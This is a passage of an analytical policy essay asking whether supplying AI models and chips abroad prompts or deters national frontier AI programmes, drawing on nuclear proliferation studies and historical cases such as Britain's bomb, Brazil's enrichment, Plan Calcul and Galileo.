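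The result depends on very few cases. It stayed statistically significant when Kroenig removed China, Israel or Pakistan, but not when he removed any two of them. In all three cases, at least one supplier went well beyond civilian help. France gave Israel a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend its nuclear tests. The Soviet Union wanted to strengthen China's deterrent. China gave Pakistan a weapon design and highly enriched uranium. These suppliers were not offering a substitute for the bomb, so the cases provide little evidence about whether offering one backfires.

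Reactors come closer to that kind of offer, and for them Kroenig found the reverse of what Fuhrmann did. Countries that had received foreign help building a research or power reactor were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons, and the difference was statistically significant in some versions of the model. Kroenig suggests that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may be working as intended, with countries giving up weapons in return for civilian help. Suppliers may also have avoided selling reactors to the countries they distrusted most, which would produce the same pattern. India isn't among his twelve recipients, so its bomb counts here as an exception to the good record of supplied reactors.

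### Why power reactors seldom led to bombs

Miller asked whether countries with nuclear energy programmes are more likely to start seeking weapons. He covered the years 1954 to 2000 and defined an energy programme by power reactors instead of agreements. He counted a country as seeking weapons only if it had taken important steps towards one, such as a cabinet-level decision, and not just debated building one.

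Countries with an operating power reactor started nuclear weapons programmes in 0.17 per cent of years, compared with 0.25 per cent for countries without one. If reactors under construction also count, the rate is higher for countries with a reactor, at 0.51 per cent (only four starts in 780 country-years) compared with 0.20 per cent (eleven in 5,418). A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Iran, one of the four, started its weapons programme while its reactor project was halted during the war with Iraq.

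Miller then ran nine statistical models, using three measures of energy programmes and three sets of controls. In seven, energy programmes appeared to reduce the odds of seeking weapons slightly, but none of the nine estimates was clearly different from zero. In one of the other two models, which controlled for wealth and industry, the odds were 40 per cent higher for countries with energy programmes. In the same model, a substantial industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven. Because so few countries started weapons programmes, Miller's data cannot rule out a moderate effect, as he acknowledges, but a large one should have been easier to detect.

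The record of completed bombs is similar. Four of the nine countries that had an energy programme by the end of their pursuit of weapons succeeded, as did three of the eight that had none. A foreign consortium briefly worked on a reactor in North Korea, and if that counts as an energy programme, the figures become five of ten and two of seven, so one doubtful case turns a negligible difference into a substantial one.

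To reduce the selection problem, Miller compared a country's reactors in one year with its weapons decisions in the next, so that a reactor begun after a weapons programme couldn't count as its cause. He also controlled for disputes, rivalries and alliances. He did not control for cooperation agreements or sensitive assistance, because nuclear energy might lead to weapons through them, and controlling for them could hide a real effect.

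Miller explains the weak link by arguing that energy programmes make a bomb easier to build but harder to get away with. They involve regular foreign purchases, visible sites and usually inspections, so a weapons effort alongside them is more likely to attract attention. In 1983 the CIA found no weapons programme in Iraq and thought any such programme would depend on a foreign reactor. Iraq was in fact working on enrichment, largely in secret, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War stopped it. An energy programme also gives a country more to lose from sanctions. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had operating programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

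The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* similarly calls the near-term proliferation threat from reactor sales "far from clear", partly because nearly every country now belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

However, Miller's explanation creates its own selection problem. If power reactors attract scrutiny, governments that want a bomb may avoid them, which would make energy programmes look safer than they are. His definition also excludes research reactors, including CIRUS. It's quite possible that inspected power reactors rarely lead to weapons and that an uninspected research reactor helped India get them. The three studies' results conflict less than their titles suggest, because Fuhrmann counted almost any civilian cooperation, Kroenig counted the most dangerous technology, and Miller counted power stations.

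### What would count as sensitive help in AI

For AI suppliers, the most useful idea in this debate is that general and sensitive help have different effects. The distinction is hard to apply because, as Hatz notes, AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. Suppliers could reasonably ask instead whether the help teaches the recipient to use the current model or to make the next one.

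Renting a model over the internet is mostly general help. A ministry's engineers learn to build software around the model, but not how to assemble the training data or keep a training run going across thousands of chips. Sending the recipient people who have trained frontier models would be sensitive help, since much of what they know comes from trial and error. In a nuclear parallel that Kroenig describes, Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they had supplied was fully working. Open weights and distillation are hard to classify because they transfer some of the capability without the full method for making it.

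Chips are more like CIRUS, because a recipient that bought them to run models can later use them to train one. But CIRUS could go on making plutonium for decades, whereas chips bought this year will be poorly suited to frontier training within a few years. The people who learn to operate them will remain useful for longer, provided they stay in the country.

The nuclear record also suggests that help does less for countries that start far behind. In Kroenig's main model, a substantial industrial base raised the chance of acquiring a bomb about 31-fold, far more than sensitive help did. A few thousand second-tier chips are similarly unlikely to turn a country with little computing power into a frontier developer. They could matter much more to a country whose strong laboratories are short of hardware, as China's have been.

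Miller's finding is less reassuring for AI than for reactors, because the restraint he describes comes from governments determined to stop the spread of weapons. No supplier threatens France with sanctions for backing Mistral. If supply makes a frontier programme cheaper and nobody penalises the attempt, the technical help is not offset by political pressure, as it was in the nuclear case. Some deals do come with conditions, but the conditions on the best-known deals are mostly meant to keep chips away from China.

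Fuhrmann's finding about threats suggests watching recipients that expect a hostile neighbour to use frontier AI against them. They might start a programme after receiving help that would not prompt a safer government to do so. An ally's protection could weaken that motive. In Kroenig's data, countries in a defence pact with a nuclear power were less likely to acquire a bomb, although the statistical evidence was fairly weak. Threats can also emerge after a supplier has provided help. CIRUS had been running for four years when China tested its bomb, so a supplier who judged India by Nehru's speeches in 1960 would have underestimated what the reactor might later be used for.

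## The case that dependence on a supplier drives states to build their own

Foreign supply can make a national programme cheaper, as the CIRUS reactor did for India, and it can also give a government a reason to want one. A ministry that has never used a good AI model has little idea how disruptive losing it would be. After two years of daily use, it knows both this and which foreign government could take the model away. If the same supplier gives other countries a better model, officials also see that their country ranks lower, and they may resent this even when their own model does everything they need.

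Three things can trigger this reaction: an actual cut-off, the fear of one, or a supplier's deliberate degrading of the product. After a cut-off, such as the American one of June 2026, a government has to fill the gap quickly, and a new national programme is rarely the quickest way. A government that only fears a cut-off can keep using the foreign product while it builds a replacement. One that receives a degraded product puts up with the shortfall every day and can often measure it. The triggers can also combine, as they did when Washington halted sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and Chinese buyers learned that they could lose access even to a degraded chip.

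### Why leverage drives customers away

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models what happens when one country controls something that everyone else needs. Its main example is American financial services. Banks want to use the payment system that other banks use, so the biggest system is the most useful and the hardest to replace.

In the model, governments first set policy for their own firms, for instance by subsidising a domestic payment system or restricting the foreign one. The dominant supplier then makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer of continued access in return for a payment or some other concession. If a firm earns V with access and V₀ without it, it will accept any demand up to V − V₀, so the supplier demands that amount and the firm keeps V₀. The supplier gains from anything that widens the gap, including discouraging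 its customers from using domestic alternatives. Howard Lutnick's hope that Chinese developers would get "addicted" to American technology fits this incentive fairly well.

Suppose a country earns 100 with the foreign system but would earn only 40 if it lost access, because its own system has hardly any users. The supplier takes 60, leaving the country with 40. If the government had banned the foreign system and subsidised its own, all domestic firms would have used the domestic system, their use would have improved it, and the country would have earned 60. A government that expects this will build its own system, and the supplier will get nothing.

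In the basic model, every country does this and stops using the foreign system altogether. They all end up worse off than if no country had such power. Each departure can also make the shared system less useful to the countries that remain, which Clayton and colleagues call a "fragmentation doom loop". They consider complete separation an extreme result and generally expect only a tendency towards it.

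No firm in this model ever loses access, because it either accepts the offer or has already left on its government's orders. The model therefore covers only the fear of a cut-off. It assumes that a country can't build a replacement in the first few years after losing access, so it has to invest beforehand.

The supplier can do better by committing to take less. If it binds itself to taking only 20 per cent of the 100 the country earns with access, it gets 20 and the country keeps 80, more than the 60 it could earn alone. In this example the country would stay for any share below 40 per cent. Clayton and colleagues interpret bodies such as the World Trade Organization partly as promises of this kind, which benefit the dominant power even if they restrain no other country.

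The paper doesn't model deliberately degraded supply, but the same arithmetic applies. If the country earns only 70 with an inferior version, it will stay only if the supplier takes less than about 14 per cent. A supplier of second-tier goods therefore has less room to use its leverage than a supplier of the best. This limit depends on how good the domestic alternative would be. A country that could earn only 10 alone would accept the inferior version even if the supplier took 85 per cent, and most middle powers are probably closer to that position in frontier AI.

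The model also implies that a fairly small alternative can remove much of the supplier's power. In a simple version of the paper's production function, with an illustrative elasticity of substitution of five, losing a supplier that provides 95 per cent of an input would raise the input's cost by 111 per cent. The increase would be 61 per cent if the supplier provided 85 per cent of the input, and 19 per cent if it provided half. This is a good argument for paying for a fallback, but the fallback needn't be at the frontier.

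*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) notes that Clayton and colleagues don't examine where in the trade network the supplier's power comes from. The paper returns to the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that how dependent a country is on a trade relationship depends on how well it could find substitutes if the relationship ended. By that standard, a country that could switch from a rented American model to a Chinese open-weight one is less dependent than one would guess from its spending on the American model.

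### Britain after the Act of 1946

British and Canadian scientists had worked with the Americans on the wartime atomic bomb, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, expected the partnership to continue. He pressed President Truman for cooperation from August 1945 but, according to *What's the context?* (2022), from the British government's history blog, received little more than soothing replies. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, or McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing nuclear information.

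In October 1946, two of Attlee's economic ministers objected to the cost of a uranium enrichment plant. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, had just come from an unpleasant meeting with his American counterpart, and an official later recalled him insisting on a British bomb with a Union Jack on top of it. On 8 January 1947, a small group of ministers decided to build a bomb. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 Congress changed the law so that nuclear cooperation with Britain could resume.

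This is the best example of an actual cut-off leading to a frontier programme, but Britain's ambition was older than the Act. Ministers had approved a reactor to make plutonium eight months earlier, in December 1945. *What's the context?* also describes Attlee as convinced that the bomb had changed the whole basis of future warfare. Britain would quite possibly have wanted its own bomb anyway, but the Act forced it to work out for itself much that the Americans already knew.

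The Americans had also sharply restricted what they told British scientists in early 1943, and London considered going ahead alone. But the minister in charge had already warned Churchill that building the necessary plants in wartime was out of the question. Brown reports in *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years* that Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers even for a pilot plant. Churchill instead negotiated Britain's return to the American project that August. Britain had much the same grievance in 1943 as in 1946, but in 1943 it lacked the means to act on it.

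The McMahon Act also shut out Canada, which had uranium, experienced scientists and, from 1947, one of the best research reactors in the world. Canada never built a bomb. Its government had said in December 1945 that it had no intention of making one, and it kept to that position after losing access to American information.

### Reactor fuel for Brazil and Argentina

In the early 1970s, countries outside the communist bloc depended on the United States for nearly all their enriched uranium. By 1974 they had asked for more than the American plants could produce. *Allocation of Uranium Enrichment Services to Fuel Foreign and Domestic Nuclear Reactors*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined how Washington allocated the remaining capacity. In June 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission signed provisional contracts to fuel one reactor in Egypt, one in Israel and two in Iran, because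 the president had promised them. It then made its contracts for Brazil's next two reactors conditional. The Brazilians had done nothing to provoke this, but they could see that other countries had priority.

On 27 June 1975 Brazil signed a nuclear agreement with West Germany, which Gall (1976) put at between two and eight large reactors, worth $2 billion to $8 billion. Brazil would also get plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel. The United States wouldn't sell these, which gave West Germany, a rival supplier, a chance to make the sale. Bandarra (2021), in *From Bonn with love*, lists West Germany's reasons for agreeing as holding the governing coalition together, helping the German nuclear industry and making an experimental enrichment method commercially viable.

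Washington had limited the German deal before Brazil and West Germany signed it. According to the Wilson Center's *US Diplomatic Efforts Stalled Brazil's Nuclear Program in 1970s*, American officials got Bonn to withdraw its offer of centrifuges, the best enrichment technology, late in the negotiations. Brazil had to settle for the "jet nozzle", which turned out to be impractical. After the signing, in January 1977, the Carter administration asked Bonn to suspend the whole deal for review, and in 1978 Congress tightened the conditions for nuclear exports.

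In 1978 Brazil's president authorised a secret nuclear programme outside international inspection. Its aims included domestic uranium enrichment, a nuclear-powered submarine and nuclear explosives. The navy developed its own centrifuges, and in 1987 the government announced that it could enrich uranium, but Brazil didn't build a bomb.

Brazil was reacting partly to degraded supply. The inspections attached to the German deal limited what Brazilian researchers could do with what they received, so a separate programme offered them freedom from those limits as well as fuel. The Wilson Center also cites an admiral's suggestion that disappointment with the jet nozzle may have helped win approval for an air force project on laser enrichment. Perosa Junior, in *A política estadunidense de não proliferação nuclear e o governo Geisel*, links the origins of the secret programme to Washington's change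 from leniency to confrontation.

*We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency*, a study of Henry Kissinger's dealings with Brazil, concludes that Brazil would have accepted new non-proliferation commitments in return for American help, but Carter's election ended the negotiations. Kissinger's softer policy would still have let Brazil master the whole fuel cycle, so American pressure probably does more to explain why Brazil worked in secret than why it wanted the technology.

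Argentina sought independence because it feared a cut-off, about ten years before it faced a real one. Dunlap's University of Chicago dissertation describes how the country chose its first power reactor in the late 1960s. The planners strongly preferred a design that runs on natural uranium because the United States had an effective monopoly on enriched uranium.

In 1978, the Carter administration stopped supplying enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors because the country refused inspections of all its nuclear sites. On 18 November 1983, the head of Argentina's atomic energy commission, Carlos Castro Madero, announced that the country had secretly learned to enrich uranium, and called this a legitimate response to the American decision. The CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983) notes that Argentina had long wanted a complete nuclear fuel cycle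 free from inspection. The CIA also thought that nuclear officials had timed the announcement to protect their budget, since a civilian president who had campaigned against weapons research was about to take office.

Dunlap similarly finds that Argentina's aims changed little after 1975, although the American law indirectly encouraged domestic technology. The result was modest. World Nuclear News' *Argentina celebrates enrichment plant reactivation* gives the original plant's capacity as 20,000 units of enrichment work a year, roughly a sixth of what one large power reactor needs. Even so, the CIA reported that officials in Brazil and Chile who were suspicious of Argentina were using the plant to argue for uninspected research of their own.

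### Iran's grievance against Eurodif

Iran's experience with Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France, is less clear proof that foreign supply can't be trusted than is often claimed. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the shah lent France's atomic energy commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant, which entitled Iran to buy 10 per cent of its output. He paid another $180 million in 1977 for future deliveries. After the 1979 revolution, Iran itself cancelled the contract because Ayatollah Khomeini wasn't interested in nuclear power at first.

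Iran and France then spent over a decade arguing about money. A settlement at the end of 1991 returned $1.6 billion to Iran, including interest, and kept it as an indirect shareholder. By then Iran had changed its mind and wanted the uranium. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990, and never delivered any. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs later explained that under the 1991 agreements Iran had no right to the plant's uranium or access to its technology. Although Iran had cancelled its original order, it had a fair complaint as a part-owner that couldn't get the product.

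However, the refusal came too late to have started Iran's enrichment programme. Iran later told international inspectors that it had decided in 1985, during its war with Iraq, to develop centrifuges, and it obtained designs from a smuggling network in 1987. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* describes a secret weapons effort, the Amad Plan, which Iran halted in late 2003 and then divided into open and covert activities. Eurodif gave Iranian diplomats a good argument for self-sufficiency, which some of them doubtless believed, but it is weak evidence that unreliable supply leads a state to start a programme.

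### The computers that France and India couldn't buy

In the 1960s the United States would sell France almost anything, but it refused to help with France's independent nuclear force. *US Nuclear and Strategic Delivery System Assistance to France* (Bundy, 1964), a presidential directive, set out this policy. By then the United States was again helping Britain with its nuclear weapons, so French officials could see that Washington trusted Britain more than France.

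Large computers were an awkward case because both weapons designers and weather forecasters could use them. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, written around the end of 1964, Rusk was still undecided about two computer sales. He did want to let France have 63 kilograms of enriched uranium under a 1959 agreement, because a refusal would look like breaking a promise, but no such promise covered the computers. Washington refused an export licence in May 1965, according to Mounier-Kuhn's *Les supercalculateurs* (2013).

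In 1966 Charles de Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul, a programme to create a national computer industry. The plan was mainly for medium-sized business computers, and Mounier-Kuhn describes its idea of a large machine as very vague, so it was a less direct response to the American export ban than it appears. In October 1966 France and the United States agreed that the civilian side of the French atomic energy commission could buy American computers, though the ban remained for the weapons division. A year later the civilian side took delivery of a Control Data 6600, then the fastest computer in the world. By 1969 France had more large computers than any country except the United States.

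A decade after the refusal, France still had no substitute. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* reported that the weapons division wanted a newer Control Data machine and that the French government attached "very great practical and symbolic significance" to it. In 1976, the company at the centre of Plan Calcul merged with a firm part-owned by the American company Honeywell.

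The refusal didn't keep France from the hydrogen bomb, which it tested in August 1968. Billaud and Journé (2008), in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, show that the authorities gave thermonuclear research little support before 1966, so computers were only one of the designers' problems. Plan Calcul also had causes besides the refusal. General Electric had taken control of Bull, France's leading computer maker, in 1964, and *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the programme's archives, places the plan within de Gaulle's wider Cold War policy of national independence. The American refusal made the plan easier to justify and probably more urgent, but the government didn't build what Washington had refused to sell.

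India's experience with supercomputers is closer to second-tier supply. In the late 1980s the United States let India buy a Cray for weather forecasting, but a weaker one than it had asked for. In 1988 India founded a national computing centre, which produced a parallel supercomputer, PARAM 8000, in 1991. India was now independent of Cray, but the new machine still relied on imported processors.

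Another Cray sale to India later fell through after long delays. In a press report reproduced in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021), an official of the US Chamber of Commerce called the affair "a horror story" for American business and for non-proliferation. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned for tight controls, thought the fact that India had to develop its own supercomputer "vindicates our policy". Both accepted that the controls had led India to build its own, but they disagreed about whether that mattered. Milhollin argued that a country that has to build its own computer gets it later and with more trouble.

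### A blurred signal from space

Satellite navigation is the closest parallel to sub-frontier AI, because the United States gave the world a deliberately worse version of its own system. From 1990 the American military added errors of up to 100 metres to the civilian GPS signal, while keeping an accurate signal for its own forces. Anyone with a receiver at a known location could measure how much accuracy the United States was withholding.

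President Clinton switched off the deliberate errors in the civilian GPS signal in May 2000, making it about ten times more accurate. Europe still went on to build a rival system, which suggests that poor quality wasn't its main reason for wanting one. European ministers approved Galileo in March 2002, after Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, had written to allied defence ministers to object. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites wouldn't be able to degrade the signal. Europe carried on, and Galileo began offering services in December 2016.

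The Europeans still worried that a foreign military could switch off GPS or make it less accurate in a crisis. But fear of a cut-off only partly explains why they built Galileo. They also wanted a share of the industry, and the European Commission had promoted the project as a source of jobs and exports since 1999.

China approved its BeiDou satellite navigation system in 1994 and completed global coverage in 2020. A retired Chinese officer later claimed that the army had lost track of missiles during the 1996 Taiwan crisis because the Americans interfered with GPS. Whether or not that is true, China had approved BeiDou two years earlier. China also joined Europe's Galileo project in 2003, was excluded from the sensitive parts, and expanded BeiDou from a regional system into a global one. Indian newspapers often trace the country's own system, NavIC, to an American refusal to provide GPS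 data during the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan, but the government approved NavIC seven years after the war.

These programmes are good evidence that cheap foreign supply may not satisfy a large power, even after the supplier stops degrading it. Europe, China and India were all planning for wars or crises in which Washington might not be on their side, and better accuracy in peacetime did not protect them against that. Similarly, access to a better foreign AI model wouldn't necessarily reassure a defence ministry.

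The Galileo parallel is less helpful on cost. Europe spent around €10 billion over two decades to match GPS, which changed little in that time. With maintenance and replacements, Galileo will go on matching it fairly well, whereas a frontier AI model falls behind within months. Galileo is also useful even when GPS is working perfectly, because phones combine signals from several systems.

Most countries with access to GPS never built a rival. Canada, Australia and Brazil used the degraded signal for ten years and then the better one. Japan launched satellites that mainly improve GPS over its own territory. The states that built complete systems were large powers that could already launch their own satellites.

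### Restrictions that produced no programme

Histories of national programmes naturally start with the programmes and work back to a slight that might explain them. A fairer test would start with the restrictions and count how many led to a programme. The 1946 restriction on Canada did not, and neither did several others.

In 1960 Britain cancelled its own ballistic missile, Blue Streak, and arranged to buy an American one, Skybolt. The United States cancelled Skybolt in late 1962, which humiliated Britain and exposed its dependence. Britain could have revived its unfinished missile programme, but within weeks Harold Macmillan's government accepted Kennedy's offer of Polaris, a better missile. Britain has bought or leased its submarine-launched missiles from the United States ever since.

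South Korea planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the mid-1970s, and the United States pressed it to stop. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* examines this American effort and those in Iran, Brazil and Pakistan, and concludes that optimism about America's ability to dissuade countries is misplaced. South Korea nevertheless dropped the purchase in early 1976 and has never built a commercial reprocessing plant. It relied on American troops for its defence and American finance for its reactors, so it had far more to lose from defiance than Brazil did.

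After voting to leave the European Union, Britain lost its expected access to the secure signal of Galileo, which it had helped to pay for and design. In 2018 the government set aside £92 million to plan a British satellite navigation system, which it thought might cost £3 billion to £5 billion. It dropped the plan in 2020. Britain resented losing access and could afford its own system, but it could still use the American military signal. A middle power that loses access to an American AI model may find it harder to give up on building its own, because the best alternative supplier is China.

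## The case that supply changes little, or only turns ambition into hedging

Most countries that relied on the blurred GPS signal never built a rival, and China kept building its own system after the United States stopped the blurring. The signal's quality seems to have made little difference to these decisions. AI may be similar, in that a few states will try to build frontier models whatever they can buy, most could never afford to, and the supplier's choices have only a small effect.

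In a milder version of this view, supply plays a larger role. Foreign technology brings a state within reach of a capability, and the state deliberately stops there, keeping the option open. Both versions come from research on why states do or don't build nuclear weapons.

### Three reasons to want a bomb

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) argues that what it calls the security model leaves out too much. According to this model, states seek nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat that they can't meet in any other way. Most American officials and scholars in the mid-1990s thought this was obvious.

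In the security model, when one state builds a nuclear bomb, another feels threatened and builds its own. The Soviet Union responded to the United States, Britain and France to the Soviet Union, India to China, and Pakistan to India. A state too weak to build its own can rely on a nuclear-armed ally, but it can't be sure the ally would risk retaliation to defend it. The model can also explain restraint. South Africa's government felt threatened when Cuban troops arrived in Angola in 1975, and it destroyed its six bombs in 1991, after the threat had faded.

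In Sagan's domestic politics model, countries build the bomb because groups inside them gain from it. Scientists get budgets, officers get a new mission and politicians get something popular to announce. His main example is India, which tested a bomb ten years after China's 1964 test. A frightened government would hardly have waited that long, and Indira Gandhi was in political trouble at home when the test came. In the norms model, a bomb symbolizes what sort of country its owner is. France under de Gaulle wanted the bomb because great powers had bombs and it wanted to be a great power.

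Sagan thinks each model explains some cases well and others badly. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* replies that domestic politics and norms themselves depend on security, so the older security-based view still explains the most.

Supply affects each of these motives differently. A supplied AI model gives a country some protection against a neighbour with a better one, since it can find many of the same software flaws. It will do much less for a research ministry that wants a large programme to run, or for a president who wants the prestige of unveiling a national model, because renting an older American model brings none.

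### What predicted weapons programmes

Statistical studies mostly support the idea that threats and means affect whether countries pursue nuclear weapons. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the path to a bomb into three stages and estimated what moved countries along it. They found that weapons programmes were associated with economic development, a threatening environment, the lack of a great-power protector and weak ties to the world economy.

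*Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Jo and Gartzke, 2007) used data from 1939 to 1992 to examine separately which countries started nuclear weapons programmes and which had weapons. It measured technical capability with an index of resources such as uranium deposits, electricity and nuclear engineers. Threats and technical capability predicted which countries started programmes, while threats, economic capacity and domestic politics helped to predict which ones had a bomb. Countries that had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a programme.

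The studies of civilian help support the same conclusion. A substantial industrial base made far more difference than sensitive assistance in Kroenig's main model, and far more than nuclear energy programmes in one of Miller's. Protection seems to matter too. *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* combines statistics with a history of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and finds that guarantees significantly reduce allies' inclination to seek nuclear weapons.

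Having the means to build nuclear weapons does not by itself lead a country to build them. Sagan cites an estimate that about thirty countries in the mid-1990s could have built them in a crash programme, and most of those countries had none. Many countries that start a weapons programme never acquire a bomb. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2023) counts more than thirty states that began programmes and only ten that succeeded.

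None of these results is very secure, though. The political scientist Mark Bell re-examined the statistical literature in 2016, testing whether 31 variables held up across many models and could predict cases left out of the data. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, summarise his result as damning because no variable did so consistently, and they mostly agree with him. Bell also concluded that the weak correlations don't prove the variables have no effect, which applies equally to threats, wealth and civilian supply. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* gives two reasons why findings in this field are fragile. Governments hide their weapons programmes, so researchers disagree about who had one and when, and so few programmes have succeeded that reclassifying one or two can change a finding.

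It is also difficult to argue from these studies that supply changes little, because a study that finds a country's "means" decisive may have measured part of the effect of supply. Jo and Gartzke found that countries with more technical capability were more likely to start weapons programmes, but some of that capability came from abroad. Indian engineers who trained in Illinois, for example, count towards India's means.

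### China, and countries that can't afford the frontier

China's nuclear weapons programme is the best precedent for the claim that China would seek independence in AI whatever the United States sold it. Sagan traces the programme to American nuclear threats at the end of the Korean War and during the Taiwan crises of the 1950s, and to Moscow's unreliability as an ally. In early 1955, Mao's government decided to build a bomb. The Soviet Union gave it a great deal of help over the next few years, but refused to hand over a sample weapon in 1959 and withdrew its experts in 1960. China tested a bomb in October 1964. It wanted the bomb before, during and after the Soviet help, though that help almost certainly sped up the work.

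The order of events in AI is similar, since Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014, long before the broad American controls on AI chips. A government that expects a conflict with its supplier has a reason to want its own technology, however good the supplier's chips are. What it can buy may still affect how much it spends and how fast it moves.

For nearly everyone else, the argument is about cost. An Arms Control Wonk (2017) post on the economics of the bomb points out that a country's total output is a better guide to the resources it can command than its income per person. By that measure, Switzerland and Norway are small despite their wealth, and frontier AI is far more expensive than a first atomic bomb was. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, and concludes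 that no coalition of middle powers could match this dollar for dollar.

The existing stock of computing power is just as lopsided. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) puts the October 2025 stock at the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 members combined. These counts must leave out many chips, since American companies were deploying millions that year, but the ranking would change only if the omissions were very uneven across countries.

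If this is right, a country such as Italy will not train a frontier model whether America sells it the best AI, second-rate AI or nothing. Leicht made this point about chips to 80,000 Hours in June 2026. He argued that China will develop its own chips if it can't buy American ones, but that Europeans in the same position would have no chips in five years.

### The price of a serious attempt

Leicht also gives the fullest estimate of what an independent frontier programme would cost. In *The Moonshot* (2026), written just after the June cut-off, he concluded that a group of democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model without American permission.

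| Item | Leicht's estimate, $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Blackwell-class chips, in data centres | 275–300 |
| Renting or taking over existing computing power at the start | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Buying much of the existing national AI sector | 25 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |
| Payments to keep the public and industry on side | 80 |

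These items total $486 billion to $511 billion. Three million Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100, would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. If each is worth two H100s, the project would need about 76 times the computing power that the *Blueprint* counted in the G7 outside America. Even if that count was ten times too low, the project would need more than seven times the actual amount.

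Leicht estimated the number of chips by assuming the project would need about as much computing power as one major American laboratory has scheduled. It would serve few customers but do more research. He says his figures could be off by a lot, though he is reasonably confident of the order of magnitude. The staff bill includes a founding group of about seven people, each offered a package worth hundreds of millions of dollars because they would have to give up shares in American laboratories. The $80 billion for public support, which covers costs such as energy subsidies and payments to regions with data centres, is the least certain number in the table.

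He also rejects the usual argument that it could be done more cheaply. The famously low costs of Chinese models such as DeepSeek R1 cover only the final training run. A laboratory also needs computing power for earlier experiments, further training afterwards, and running its own coding agents. Moonshot matched Grok 4 with far less computing power, but half a year later, so a coalition that aimed for the same result would end up with a sub-frontier model.

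Leicht thinks the rich democracies together could afford the $125 billion a year, which is less than a fifth of what Brookings expects the five American companies to spend in 2026. But he doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would join, because each has more to gain from good relations with Washington. That leaves the European Union, Canada and Australia as the likely members. They would have to buy nearly all their chips from an American company while announcing that they meant to escape American control. If everything went well, they might deploy a frontier model about two years after starting.

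Leicht told 80,000 Hours that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion to the project's cost, because chips would get scarcer, the American laboratories would get further ahead and Washington would become more alert to the threat. By that estimate, the project would have cost at least $600 billion by December 2026. He expected treasuries to approve one price only to learn that it had gone up, and concluded that the project was "probably just not going to happen". *The Moonshot* says outright that "in the real world, none of this will happen."

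This supports the view that supply changes little, but Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he would favour the project if political will appeared and the United States refused to make access deals or stopped sending chips even to allied data centres. So the terms of supply could still matter in an extreme case. In less extreme cases, they affect whether a government spends a few billion on something smaller.

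### Stopping short on purpose

That smaller programme may be meant as a hedge. In *Never Say Never Again* (2003), Ariel Levite, a former senior official in Israel's atomic energy commission, defined nuclear hedging as a strategy of keeping, or appearing to keep, a realistic option to acquire nuclear weapons fairly quickly. The state had to be able to do this with its own technology, within several weeks to a few years.

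Levite studied states that had turned away from the bomb and found that they seldom gave it up in a single decision. They slowed down, kept their nuclear plants and staff, and waited to see whether they would need them. A hedging state could therefore be moving toward a bomb or away from one, and outsiders can't always tell which. Hedging also differs from latency, the technical capacity to build a bomb, because a hedging state intends to keep that option open. The Netherlands has some latency because it has a large uranium enrichment plant, but hardly anyone thinks it is hedging.

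Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, distinguished three types of nuclear hedging in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022). Technical hedgers have useful civilian technology and take care not to rule out building a bomb. Insurance hedgers have a powerful protector and want to be able to build a bomb quickly if it abandons them. Hard hedgers face a serious threat without such a protector, and develop many parts of a weapons programme while their leaders remain undecided. Most American allies would be insurance hedgers in AI, if they hedge at all. China is not hedging, because its companies are already trying to reach the frontier.

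Of the several insurance hedgers, only France went on to build its own bomb, according to *US security assurances and nuclear weapon proliferation* (2024). The paper adds that others might follow because President Trump has made allies doubt America's commitment to them. The record is reassuring for a supplier, but it comes from decades when allies mostly trusted that commitment.

### What a state gets from being nearly able

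Fuhrmann and Tkach's *Almost Nuclear* (2015) introduced a dataset of enrichment and reprocessing plants that shows which countries had nuclear latency from 1939 to 2012. It includes laboratory and pilot plants as well as commercial ones. Thirty-two countries had at least one plant, among them Norway, which ran a small reprocessing plant in the 1960s. The dataset measures latency well but hedging only indirectly, because plants are easier to observe than intentions.

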